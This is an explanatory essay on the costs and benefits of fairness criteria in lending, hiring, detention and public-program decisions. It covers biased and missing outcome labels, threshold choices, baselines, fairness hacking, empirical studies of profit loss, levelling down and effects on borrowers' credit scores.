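A hypothetical employer has records on 3,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Half of each group are strong candidates, who succeed in the job 75% of the time, and half are weak candidates, who succeed 25% of the time. The employer wants to make as many correct decisions as possible, so it should hire the strong candidates in both groups. But supervisors have recorded 40% of group B's successes as failures. Strong candidates in group B therefore appear to succeed only 45% of the time, and if the employer trusts the records, it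 hires nobody from group B.

| Rule | Correct decisions according to the records | Correct decisions in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Hire strong candidates in group A only | 2,950 | 2,750 |
| Hire strong candidates in both groups | 2,900 | 3,000 |

Equal opportunity leads the employer to the better rule. The supervisors' mistakes affect strong and weak candidates equally, so hiring the strong ones still gives a recorded true positive rate of 75% in both groups. The employer could keep rejecting everyone in group B only by also rejecting everyone in group A, which would look far worse on the records. Equal opportunity therefore appears to reduce the number of correct decisions by 50, but actually increases it by 250.

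Blum and Stangl's theorem assumes that the truly best rule selects the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both, with its mistakes spread evenly, so the groups' true base rates are equal. The records may omit some of group B's successes or failures, mislabel some of its successes, or both. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, requiring equal opportunity recovers that rule however severe these problems are, unless they erase a whole category. A small group B helps because the accurate records on group A then outweigh the flawed ones.

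Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that Blum and Stangl's exact conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also explain the result in terms of thresholds. These kinds of bias change the scores in group B but keep people in the same order, so a different threshold can undo the damage. If someone's true chance of a good outcome is s, the records suggest a chance of

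(1 − ν)s / ((1 − c)s + c),

where ν is the share of successes that the records mislabel as failures, and c is the share of failures that remain in the data divided by the share of successes that remain. If nobody is missing, c is 1 and the recorded chance is (1 − ν)s.

Suppose a lender's records mark 10% of group B's repaid loans as defaults. The lender breaks even on applicants with a 70% chance of repaying, who would then have a recorded score of 0.63 in group B. A group B applicant with a recorded score of 0.65 appears to carry an expected loss of $50, but actually has a 72% chance of repaying and an expected profit of about $22. A lender that knew the error rate could set group B's threshold at 0.63 without any fairness criterion.

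Other criteria can fail where equal opportunity works. In the employer's records, hiring the strong candidates gives a false positive rate of 25% in group A and 39% in group B, because many of group B's successes are recorded as failures. Equalized odds would therefore rule out the best policy. Demographic parity would work here, since mislabeling does not change how many people a rule selects, but it can fail when successes are missing from the data. In one of Blum and Stangl's cases, half of each group would succeed and a rule can identify them perfectly, but half of group B's successes never enter the records. That rule then selects half of the people recorded in group A but only a third of those recorded in group B. Equalizing those shares would force the decision-maker to select some people who would fail or reject some who would succeed.

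Comparing base rates does not always reveal the bias either. Blum and Stangl describe two errors that can offset each other's effect on the base rate. If a group of 800 has 200 successes and 600 failures, and the records omit two thirds of the failures and mislabel half of the successes as failures, 400 people remain and 100 of them are labeled successes. The recorded base rate is then one quarter, the same as the true rate.

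It is hard to know whether true base rates are equal. If a recorded difference is real, a fairness requirement that erases it has an economic cost, but we can't tell from biased records alone whether it is real. Blum and Stangl point to crimes that groups are said to commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Showing that the underlying rates are similar requires evidence from outside the arrest data. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting outcomes less prone to such errors, such as arrests for violent offences instead of minor ones.

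A decision-maker may also record an outcome accurately but choose the wrong outcome to predict. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies a US hospital that automatically enrolled the riskiest 3% of patients in a special care program. The hospital's algorithm predicted health care costs, not health needs. Enrolled black patients had about 6.5 chronic illnesses on average and enrolled white patients about 5.1, which suggests that black patients had to be sicker to get in. With models trained to predict illness, the averages were 7.6 for black patients and 7.4 for white patients. The hospital could therefore have reached sicker patients of both races while nearly closing the gap. But when Auerbach and colleagues measured performance by the enrolled patients' costs instead, they found no evidence of a free improvement.

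### Outcomes that nobody observed

A lender does not know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The problem is especially important when the lender lowers a threshold, because the new borrowers are the kind of applicants it used to reject.

Suppose 100 applicants in group B have a score just below the threshold, and 60 of them would repay. In the past, a loan officer phoned them and approved the ten who seemed most reliable, of whom eight repaid. The recorded repayment rate at this score is therefore 80%, so lending to the other 90 appears to be worth $9,000. But only 52 of them would repay, and the lender would lose $11,000. The gain appears free only because the officer chose applicants using judgment that the score does not reflect. A lender can also make the opposite error if its model underestimates how often a group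 repays, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid.

Coston and colleagues examined 7,414 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9% of them. They simulated funding decisions and defaults from these data so that they would know every applicant's outcome. Evaluating models only on funded applicants understated the disparity between richer and poorer regions and overstated some models' accuracy. Their method predicts the missing outcomes from funded applicants who look similar. It assumes that the recorded features explain the bank's past decisions, an assumption the loan officer's phone calls would violate.

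A lender can avoid that assumption by approving some applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of such loans from a microlender. Training scores on guessed outcomes for rejected applicants helped only modestly. Using a corrected evaluation to decide how many people to approve helped more, raising profit by about 8%.

Selection rates do not have this problem because they do not depend on repayment. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a decision-maker can measure demographic parity directly, but that outcome-based fairness measures miss any disparity among the people it rejected. A lender can therefore be sure that a new policy narrows the gap in selection rates but still be quite wrong about its cost.

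### When a gain has to be paid for

The lender has no free gains left if the score is calibrated within groups, the outcomes are trustworthy, and the policy is already on the frontier. With thresholds of 0.8 for group A and 0.7 for group B, the lender earns the maximum of $130,000, and selection rates differ by 10 percentage points. Everyone it could add from group B has at most a 60% chance of repaying, and everyone it could drop from group A has at least an 80% chance. Adding or dropping any of them loses the lender at least $100 per person, so closing the gap costs at least $10,000.

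A gain in one kind of fairness can also reduce another kind, even when the lender's profit stays the same. In the worked example, lowering the shared threshold of 0.8 to 0.7 for group B alone brings the selection rates closer but widens the gap in positive predictive values. The lender gives up nothing if it counts only profit and selection rates, but it faces a trade-off if it also cares about predictive parity. The blood bank in the previous section faced the same choice between equal treatment and equal outcomes.

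In Gradient Institute's simulation, the conflict is between inclusion and caution. Equal opportunity requires the lender to accept more applicants from the disadvantaged group who would repay, which also means accepting more who would default. Equal default rates among approved applicants require the lender to be more selective in that group. Because no calculation can determine which matters more, the simulation's designers argue that a data scientist should show the trade-off to everyone with a stake in the decision instead of settling it silently. Benger and Ligett offer a compromise between fairness criteria by showing how to find the rule that comes closest to equalized odds while satisfying their strict form of predictive parity. In their tests, this rule often performed nearly as well as the best rule under predictive parity alone.

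### The baseline problem

Whether a policy costs the lender money depends on which policy it replaces. With thresholds of 0.7 for group A and 0.6 for group B, the lender approves 80% of each group and earns $100,000. The table compares this policy with four that it might replace.

| Starting policy | Profit | Gap in selection rates | Effect of switching on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for both groups | $80,000 | 20 points | +$20,000 |
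| 0.6 for both groups | $90,000 | 10 points | +$10,000 |
| 0.7 for both groups | $130,000 | 30 points | −$30,000 |
| 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B | $130,000 | 10 points | −$30,000 |

Equal selection raises profit by a quarter for a lender that started at a threshold of 0.9, but the same policy lowers profit by 23% for a lender that started at 0.7. The first lender's $20,000 gain is the extra $50,000 it would earn by moving to the most profitable thresholds, minus the $30,000 it would then lose by equalizing selection rates.

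The current policy is the right baseline for deciding whether to switch to a new one. To measure the cost of fairness itself, the lender needs to compare the most profitable policy with an efficient fair policy. By using a lottery, the lender could have equalized selection rates for $10,000 instead of $30,000, so two thirds of the apparent cost of fairness came from choosing an inefficient fair policy.

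### A practical test

A lender that wants to know whether a proposed gain is free can take four steps:

1. Calculate the profit and fairness of the current policy, the best shared threshold and the most profitable pair of thresholds. If several pairs are equally profitable, use the one with the smallest gap.
2. Check in each group whether people repay as often as their scores predict, especially near the threshold.
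3. Choose the new thresholds on one sample of past applicants, then measure profit and every relevant fairness metric on another.
4. Report how much the new policy differs from each baseline, with the uncertainty of each difference.

If the first step's pair of group-specific thresholds earns clearly more than the shared threshold on new data, then either the same score indicates a different chance of repayment in each group, or the gains and losses on loans differ between the groups.

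When an analyst uses the same sample to choose a policy and to evaluate it, luck can greatly exaggerate a free gain. Suppose 100 policies all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and the sample measures each with an independent standard error of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will be about 5 points on average. An analyst who picks that policy will report that the gap has halved, but it will still be 10 points among new applicants. Neighboring threshold pairs produce mostly the same decisions, so their errors are similar and the exaggeration is usually smaller, but a grid may contain thousands of pairs, which increases it. Luck can exaggerate profit in the same way, and a search for policies that look good on both measures will favor those with lucky errors on both. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares deliberate selection of this kind to p-hacking, in which researchers run many tests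 and report the one that succeeds.

Laufer and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a sufficiently complicated rule can have perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another, because it can memorize the right answer for each person. Thresholds are much less flexible, which reduces this danger but does not remove it.

Laufer and colleagues also measured how well such gains carry over to new people. They generated 10,000 slightly different models of each type, repeatedly drew up to 100 of them, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one sample, and tested it on another. On the Adult census data, the chosen model's gap on new people was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average for the models drawn. Performance also improved with random forests, so the gain was free, but it fell with logistic regression. On the much smaller German credit dataset,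 which had little disparity to begin with, they found no reliable improvement. The chosen model had the smallest gap on new people only about 1% of the time, roughly as often as a random pick from 100 would.

A single split of the data can give a good result by chance, and an analyst could keep splitting until the result looked good. Auerbach and colleagues therefore repeat the split several times. Each time, they choose a candidate on one half of the data and test on the other half whether it performs better for both groups and reduces the disparity. They take the median p-value across the splits, which measures how surprising the results would be if no improvement existed, and require it to be below 2.5% instead of the usual 5%. In the hospital study, with seven splits, this test supported a reduction in disparity of up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either race.

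A result that fails such a test does not show that fairness is costly, since the search may have missed a better policy or the sample may be too small. A small sample can also hide a real cost. If a lender makes 100 extra loans to people with a 65% chance of repaying, it expects to lose $5,000, with a standard error of about $4,800. About one time in six, at least 70 of them will repay and the loans will appear to break even or make money. The lender would need about 800 such loans for the expected loss to be three times its standard error.

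## How much has fairness cost in real data?

Estimates of the cost of fairness in real data vary widely. Equalizing true positive rates cost a lender about 0.6% of its profit in one study of American credit files and about 7% in another. On seven other loan datasets, post-processing methods reduced profit by 27% to 60%, while in a recent study the fairest thresholds earned the most. All of these studies applied new rules to past records, so none measured what happened when a lender or court changed its practice.

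### Two studies of American credit files

The earliest figures come from Hardt and colleagues' 2016 analysis of credit scores from 2003. They compared Asian, black, Hispanic and white people, and defined a defaulter as anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of avoiding default, so a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as a non-defaulter earns it.

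| Policy | Share of maximum profit | Cost relative to the maximum | Cost relative to a shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each race | 100% | None | Gain of 0.7% |
| Shared threshold | 99.3% | 0.7% | None |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | 19.8% | 19.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

Hardt and colleagues measured losses against the profit from the most profitable set of race-specific thresholds. For lenders that now use one threshold for everyone, the last column shows the losses recalculated against that shared threshold. The two sets of figures differ little here because the shared threshold already earned within 1% of the maximum profit.

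Demographic parity was the most expensive criterion because it went well beyond giving good borrowers an equal chance. Among people who would not default, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people under the shared threshold, but more likely to qualify under demographic parity. Equalized odds was expensive because it kept the lender from using the scores' greater accuracy among white people.

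These percentages are based on the assumption that a default on any account is a loss to the lender. Defaults on new loans are much rarer, so the costs could be quite different for a lender that counted only its own loans.

Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found a much smaller cost for equal opportunity. They compared people in lower-income neighborhoods with everyone else. A neighborhood was lower-income if its median income was less than 80% of the metropolitan area's, or of the state's if it was outside a metropolitan area. Using a national sample of credit records from 2000 to 2021, they predicted whether people who weren't already at least 90 days behind on any account would fall that far behind within two years. Among people who were up to date with payments, 14.0% in lower-income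 neighborhoods later defaulted, compared with 7.8% elsewhere.

They measured profit in points rather than money. Each repaid loan adds one point and each default subtracts four, so the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. In the most recent period they used to set thresholds, the most profitable shared threshold gave good borrowers an approval rate of 85% in lower-income neighborhoods and 91% elsewhere. The researchers lowered the threshold for lower-income neighborhoods until the two rates were about equal. They left the other threshold alone, which meant that nobody outside those neighborhoods lost a loan. The most profitable way to equalize the rates would also have raised that threshold slightly.

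When the researchers tested the thresholds on later years, closing the gap cost about 0.6% of profit. Replacing logistic regression with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, raised profit by about 1%. A lender that made both changes would earn about 0.5% more than before and eliminate a gap of seven percentage points. It would earn even more by using XGBoost with a shared threshold. Compared with that option, separate thresholds still cost 0.6%.

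The lower threshold also meant that more people who would default were approved. Among all residents of lower-income neighborhoods, the share who were approved and would repay rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who were approved and would default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. The default rate among approved residents therefore rose from about 3.8% to 5.7%.

These shares are hard to reconcile with a loss of profit. For every 100 residents, the lender gains 9.6 repaid loans and 1.8 defaults, and nothing changes in other neighborhoods. If each default cancels out four repaid loans, the net gain is equivalent to 2.4 repaid loans. The lender would lose money only if a default cancelled out more than about 5.3. Meursault and colleagues suggest that the real ratio may be as high as six for prime credit cards and closer to three for subprime lending. The Philadelphia Fed's summary for general readers,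 *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, describes the results as robust to other ratios. The safest reading is that the effect on profit was small and that the 0.6% figure makes its direction look more certain than it is.

The study also assumes that people who kept up with their existing debts would have repaid the hypothetical new loan. This avoids the problem of missing outcomes for rejected applicants, but an extra loan could push some borrowers into default.

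### What post-processing cost on seven loan datasets

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, reported far larger losses. They compared eight fairness methods on seven datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 loan applicants, with default rates of 4% to 33%. The two groups were applicants under 25, who made up 2% to 20% of each dataset, and older applicants. The baseline was a model trained with no fairness requirement.

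Three of the methods were forms of post-processing. The table shows their average effect on profit and on the gaps between the two age groups. The gap in error rates is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates.

| Method | Change in profit | Gap in error rates | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject-option classification | −31% | 75% smaller | 75% smaller |
| Equalized odds method of Hardt and colleagues | −60% | 11% larger | 26% smaller |
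| Platt scaling, which recalibrates each group's scores | −27% | 108% larger | 85% larger |

Only the first method did what it was supposed to do. The equalized odds method lost 60% of the profit and slightly widened the gap it was meant to close, so that loss can't be the cost of achieving equalized odds. One likely problem is that the researchers fitted these methods to small samples. In the smallest dataset, each sample contained about 120 applicants. About 23 of them were under 25, and perhaps seven of those defaulted, which is too few to estimate a false positive rate reliably.

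Platt scaling is instead meant to make a given score mean the same thing in both groups, so the wider gaps in error rates are not surprising. The 27% loss of profit is more unexpected. The method barely changed how well the scores ranked applicants, which suggests the lender lost money because the cut-off was in the wrong place.

Even the result for reject-option classification probably overstates the cost of well-chosen thresholds. This method approves younger applicants and rejects older ones whenever the score is close to 50%, which is equivalent to setting the threshold below 50% for younger applicants and the same distance above 50% for older ones. When one group is much larger, these equal shifts are inefficient, because equalizing selection rates costs least when the small group's threshold moves a long way and the large group's moves only slightly.

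Suppose that 10% of applicants are under 25 and that both groups have the same density of scores near break-even. Moving both thresholds by the same amount then costs about 2.8 times as much as the cheapest pair of thresholds that closes the same gap, according to the earlier approximation for small moves.

The in-processing methods appeared to cost less, with average losses of 4% to 14%. But the one with the smallest loss closed only 9% of the gap in error rates, while reject-option classification closed 75%. Cruz and Hardt criticized this kind of uneven comparison. The gap in positive predictive values was already small under the ordinary model, and all eight methods widened it.

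Kozodoi and colleagues drew Pareto frontiers from all the methods together, which give a better comparison. Reducing the gap in error rates to less than 20 percentage points cost an average of 4.9% of profit, or at most one cent per euro lent. Closing the gap completely cost more than 35% of profit. A lender could therefore remove the worst disparities cheaply, although a gap of nearly 20 points is still large.

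### Detention and public programs with limited places

A court that can detain only a fixed number of people faces a different trade-off, because detaining one person means releasing another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this trade-off in 2017 from the records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race as an input. Every policy they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. The baseline was the single threshold that prevented the most violent crime.

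| Requirement | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who were low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates for both races | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of previous convictions | 4% | 10% |

A low-risk detainee here is someone the single threshold would have released. A court would detain 300 of every 1,000 defendants. With equal detention rates across groups, 51 of those 300 would be low-risk, and the court would release 51 riskier people instead.

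The third requirement caused the smallest loss because it allows overall detention rates to differ if one group has more previous convictions. The size of the loss depends on which differences the court accepts as legitimate. If the court accepted every factor in the model, the requirement would cause no loss because it would change no decisions.

The figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data, with thresholds set on 70% of defendants and tested on the other 30%. Each test set contained only about 1,000 people, and the policy would release about 700 of them. Even if they reoffended at the 21% rate reported for black defendants in the county, the difference between a 7% and a 9% increase would be about three crimes per test. The ranking of the first two requirements is therefore less certain than the finding that all three increased crime. The figures also leave out any long-term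 effects of detention on defendants and their communities.

Public programs often have limited places too, but the reported loss from fairness there was much smaller. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied programs in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only some of the people in need. They used group-specific thresholds to equalize recall (the true positive rate) and found that accuracy hardly fell. They did not measure the financial cost.

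When places are limited, equalizing recall can have a small or large effect on how many people in need a program reaches. Suppose a program has 500 places and accepts everyone with at least a 60% chance of needing help. To equalize recall, it raises one group's threshold to 62% and lowers another's to 58%, which replaces 20 people. Those who lose a place have an average chance of about 61%, and those who gain one have an average chance of about 59%. The program can expect to reach 0.4 fewer people in need, a negligible loss. If it had to move the thresholds to 70% and 50%, it would replace about 100 people and could expect to reach ten fewer people in need.

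### Recent studies that report gains

Several studies since 2024 report that changing thresholds improved fairness and performance together. Their baselines and measures of performance explain much of this.

Ying and Thomas (2024), in *Improving Fairness in Credit Lending Models using Subgroup Threshold Optimization*, used 134,158 records from the consumer lender Home Credit. They chose a threshold for each group to equalize positive predictive values. In their paper, "positive" means a prediction of default, so they equalized the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted.

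At first, the model rejected anyone with a predicted default risk of at least 50%. About 77% of the rejected men would have defaulted, compared with 68% of the rejected women. Ying and Thomas raised the cut-off for women to 65%, so that the lender rejected only the riskier women. The share of rejected women who would have defaulted rose to 76%, a relative increase of about 12% (misprinted as 117.5% in the paper), and the gap between men and women shrank from 8.8 percentage points to 0.7. Across both sexes, the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted rose from 71% to 77%.

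That does not mean the lender would make more money. When a lender rejects only the riskiest applicants, its rejections usually become more accurate, but it also lends to everyone else. If the scores were true probabilities, the additional women approved would have only a 35% to 50% chance of repaying, and the lender in the worked example would lose $200 to $350 on average on each of them.

A second experiment used four groups that an algorithm formed from applicants' characteristics. The method raised the cut-off for all four, so the lender became more lenient towards everyone. Ying and Thomas left the effect on the lender's finances to future work.

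A later study by Ying and Haokun Du did examine profit, and it grouped applicants differently, by how complete their credit histories were. *Making AI Credit Decisions Fairer Without Sacrificing Performance* (Ying, 2026), an article from Purdue University's business school, describes the results for more than 1.53 million loan applications. Four standard types of model predicted less accurately for people with sparse histories, such as students and recent immigrants, with differences of up to 20%. The researchers compared three sets of thresholds. The set aimed only at fairness removed nearly all of the difference in performance between groups, a balanced set removed about 49%, and a set aimed at predictive performance removed about 31%.

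According to Ying, the fairness-focused policy earned the highest profit of the three because it approved good borrowers whom the lender would otherwise have rejected for lack of information. The article gives no amounts and doesn't report a policy chosen to maximize profit, which by definition would have earned at least as much on the same data. The other policies most likely earned less because they aimed at statistical measures of performance that didn't match the lender's gains and losses. The result suggests that a lender could gain from a fairness-focused policy if its current thresholds are too strict for people with short credit histories. It doesn't show what fairness would cost a lender that has already found its most profitable thresholds.

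A poor baseline also explains some of the gains reported in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Machine Learning-Based Probability of Default Modeling* (Kpatcha, 2025). Kpatcha works at SogetiLabs, part of the consultancy Capgemini. The study moves one shared threshold rather than one per group, and it measures balanced accuracy rather than money. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defaulters and the share of repayers classified correctly.

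The main experiment used 32,581 artificial loan records, so it gives little evidence about real costs. Its two groups were loans with interest rates above and below about 10.2%, not demographic groups. The results depended on the model. For XGBoost, lowering the cut-off from 50% to 38% predicted risk improved both fairness and balanced accuracy. For logistic regression, a lower cut-off improved accuracy but worsened fairness. For a random forest, a slightly higher cut-off improved fairness but worsened accuracy.

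The 50% cut-off was a poor starting point. About 78% of borrowers in this dataset repaid and 22% defaulted, so balanced accuracy weights each missed default about 3.5 times as heavily as each good borrower wrongly rejected. The best cut-off for this measure should therefore be a predicted default risk of about 22%. Kpatcha's three models reached their highest balanced accuracy at 19%, 22% and 25%. Moving the cut-off from 50% towards these values would improve performance even without a fairness goal.

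Kpatcha also tested the method on 1,000 real German credit applicants, grouped by sex. Both fairness and performance improved for the two tree-based models. The paper contradicts itself about which improved more, and about whether fairness improved at all for logistic regression.

*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) measures profit as a lending threshold changes. It found the best balance between profit and fairness at a threshold of about 0.98, which approves only the most creditworthy applicants. A threshold this strict can make the gap in approval rates between groups look small because hardly anyone gets a loan. If a lender approves 2% of one group and 1% of another, the gap is only one percentage point, but members of the first group are twice as likely to get a loan. According to the study, this policy also greatly reduces access to credit.

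### The measured costs compared

The table brings together the main results. They are not directly comparable, because the percentages refer to different things.

| Study | Groups | Requirement | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | Four racial groups | Equal opportunity | Most profitable threshold for each race | 7.2% less profit |
| Hardt and colleagues | Four racial groups | Equalized odds | Most profitable threshold for each race | 19.8% less profit |
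| Hardt and colleagues | Four racial groups | Demographic parity | Most profitable threshold for each race | 30.2% less profit |
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Black and white defendants | Three kinds of equal detention rate | One threshold, 30% detained | 4% to 9% more violent crime |
| Kozodoi and colleagues | Applicants under 25 and older | Three post-processing methods | Model with no fairness requirement | 27% to 60% less profit |
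| Kozodoi and colleagues | Applicants under 25 and older | Gap in error rates below 20 points | Most profitable model | 4.9% less profit |
| Kozodoi and colleagues | Applicants under 25 and older | No gap in error rates | Most profitable model | More than 35% less profit |
| Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani | People eligible for public programs | Equal true positive rates | Selection without a fairness requirement | Negligible loss of accuracy |
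| Meursault and colleagues | Lower-income and other neighborhoods | Equal opportunity | Most profitable shared threshold | About 0.6% less profit |
| Ying and Thomas | Women and men | Equally accurate rejections | Shared cut-off of 50% risk | More accurate rejections; profit not measured |
| Kpatcha | Women and men (German data) | Mix of fairness and accuracy | Shared cut-off of 50% risk | Both improved for two of three models; profit not measured |
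| Ying | Complete and sparse credit histories | Equal predictive performance | Two other threshold policies | Highest profit of the three; amounts not given |

### Why the costs differ

The first reason is the size of the gap between the groups. By the approximation for small moves, closing a gap twice as wide costs about four times as much. The gap depends partly on who is in the data. In the full credit data used by Meursault and colleagues, 33.8% of people in lower-income neighborhoods defaulted, compared with 19.4% elsewhere. Among people who were up to date with their payments, the gap was 6 percentage points instead of 14. A lender that ordinarily rejects people already in default therefore has a smaller gap to close than figures for the whole population suggest.

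The cost of fairness also depends on the size of the groups. Valdrighi and colleagues write a decision-maker's total loss as the sum of each group's average loss times its share of the population. Only about 18% of the people in the Philadelphia study lived in lower-income neighborhoods, so even a large loss on them would have had a limited effect on total profit. Hardt and colleagues point out that equalized odds is an exception, because even a small group can make it expensive.

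A stricter criterion usually costs more. In the credit score data, demographic parity cost more than four times as much as equal opportunity. How closely the decision-maker must meet the criterion can matter even more. In the data of Kozodoi and colleagues, requiring a closer match raised the cost from 4.9% to more than 35%.

The cost of each additional loan depends on how much the lender loses on a default. Suppose a lender approves someone whose chance of repaying is 10 percentage points below break-even. If the lender loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, this approval costs, on average, a fifth of the profit on a repaid loan. If it loses four times as much, as in the Philadelphia study, the approval costs half. Closing a gap can be expensive even when the lender loses little on each default. In the German credit experiment by Gupta and colleagues described earlier,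 the lender lost only 1% of the loan on a default, yet closing the gap between the sexes cost more than a quarter of the maximum profit. When almost every loan is profitable, a lender that closes a gap by rejecting people gives up profitable loans.

Who bears the burden of fairness depends on whether capacity is fixed. A lender with enough capital can approve more people from one group without rejecting anyone from another, and it pays for the additional defaults itself. A court with a fixed number of detention places, or a program with a fixed budget, can select one more person only by leaving out another. One way a lender can become both fairer and more profitable is to loosen a threshold that is too strict for everyone, but a court or program with fixed capacity can't benefit from this correction. If a court in Broward County could detain more people, it could avoid some of the additional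 crime, but more defendants would lose their liberty.

Whether fairness appears as a cost or a gain can depend on the baseline, as in the comparison between the old and new models in Philadelphia. The definition of profit can also change the result. Kozodoi and colleagues subtract the interest that a lender misses by rejecting a good borrower, although the lender never pays that money. In their figures, a default loses about 27.5% of the loan on average, nearly the same as the 26.6% or so that a repaid loan earns.

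Suppose a lender has 90 good applicants and approves 80 of them, along with five applicants who default. It gains one unit on each loan that is repaid and loses one on each default, so its ordinary profit is 75. Under the other definition its profit is 65, because it also loses one unit for each of the ten good applicants it rejected. If a fairness rule leads it to reject ten more good applicants, ordinary profit falls to 65, a loss of 13%. Under the other definition, the same decisions reduce profit to 45, a loss of 31%.

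## Do the people affected end up better off?

A fairness metric compares groups with each other, so it can improve even if both groups lose loans, or if one group takes on debts it can't repay. In the worked example, with 1,000 applicants in each group and a break-even probability of 0.7, two very different policies equalize selection rates and earn the lender $100,000.

| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Selection rate in each group | Loans | Repaid | Defaults | Repayers turned away |
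|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 80% | 1,600 | 1,220 | 380 | 210 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 30% | 600 | 520 | 80 | 910 |

The gap in true positive rates is also below 2 percentage points under both policies. The two policies look almost the same if we compare only profit and these two gaps, but the stricter lender rejects more than four times as many people who would have repaid.

### Levelling down

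Suppose the lender now uses a shared threshold of 0.8 and approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. It could equalize selection rates by raising group A's threshold to 0.9. Then 300 people in group A would lose their loans, nobody in group B would gain one, and the lender would earn $30,000 less. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They object to making the better-off group worse off when the other group gains nothing except a smaller gap.

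They illustrate this with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. Its developers can label more black patients with uncertain predictions as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when the false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can close it only by relabeling some white patients with uncertain predictions as low risk. They would then miss more cancers in white patients without finding any more in black patients.

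Levelling down is common because most fairness criteria require equal rates but don't specify the level. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the criterion, and changing the uncertain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, with small changes to the Fairlearn code. In each case they report, the gap shrank both because the worse-off group's rate rose and because the other group's fell. They also cite computer vision work by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods lowered the true positive rate in every group.

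A defender of parity can reply that the disadvantaged group did gain in the toolkit tests. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that this is the usual result, and that equality measures are useful for detecting problems. The better-off group's loss may also be unavoidable if places are limited, but that limit doesn't apply to a lender with spare capital.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If the lender in the worked example starts with thresholds of 0.8 for group A and 0.7 for group B, it approves 60% of A and 50% of B. It can equalize these rates by making either 100 fewer loans to group A or 100 more to group B, and each option costs $10,000. A parity rule therefore leaves the lender indifferent between the two, while a rule requiring it to approve at least 60% of each group leads it to make the extra loans.

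Levelling down can cost the lender nothing. If a lender replaces a shared threshold of 0.7 with 0.8 for group A and 0.7 for group B, it loses no money and the selection gap narrows, but the gap narrows only because 200 people in group A lose their loans. If the lender had started from a shared threshold of 0.8, moving to the same pair of thresholds would instead give loans to 200 more people in group B.

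### When extra loans do harm

Making more loans can also harm borrowers. If the lender lowers group B's threshold from 0.7 to 0.6, it makes 300 more loans, and 120 of those borrowers are likely to default. A default costs the lender money, damages the borrower's credit record, and may leave the borrower in debt for years.

Liu and colleagues model this with credit scores. A borrower's score rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same. In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. Someone who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of

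75p − 150(1 − p) = 225(p − 2/3),

so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. With these numbers, group B's results are as follows.

| Threshold for B | Selection rate | Expected change for each newly approved person | Average change across group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | +52.5 | +5.25 |
| 0.8 | 30% | +30 | +11.25 |
| 0.7 | 50% | +7.5 | +12.75 |
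| 0.6 | 80% | −15 | +8.25 |
| 0.5 | 100% | −37.5 | +0.75 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of this average against the selection rate an outcome curve. It rises to a peak and then falls. A policy causes improvement if the average change is positive, stagnation if it is zero, and decline, or "active harm", if it is negative. They say a policy causes relative harm when a group does worse than it would under a lender that only maximized profit. A threshold of 0.6 causes relative harm to group B, although the group's average score still rises.

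On this measure, group B does worse under the policy that selects 80% of each group than under the one that selects 30%, with an average gain of 8.25 points instead of 11.25. Group A gains more under the 80% policy, 26.25 points compared with 15.75.

Much depends on Liu and colleagues' assumption that any loan the lender expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. This is plausible because a lender can lose the whole amount it lent but earns only interest. If the assumption holds, profit maximization never lowers a group's average score, and it often leads the lender to make fewer loans than would be best for the group. Applicants could benefit from a fairness rule only if their chance of repaying is above the borrower's break-even point but below the lender's. In the worked example, that range is 67% to 70% and no applicants fall within it, so every loan the lender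 adds in group B below 70% lowers the group's average score.

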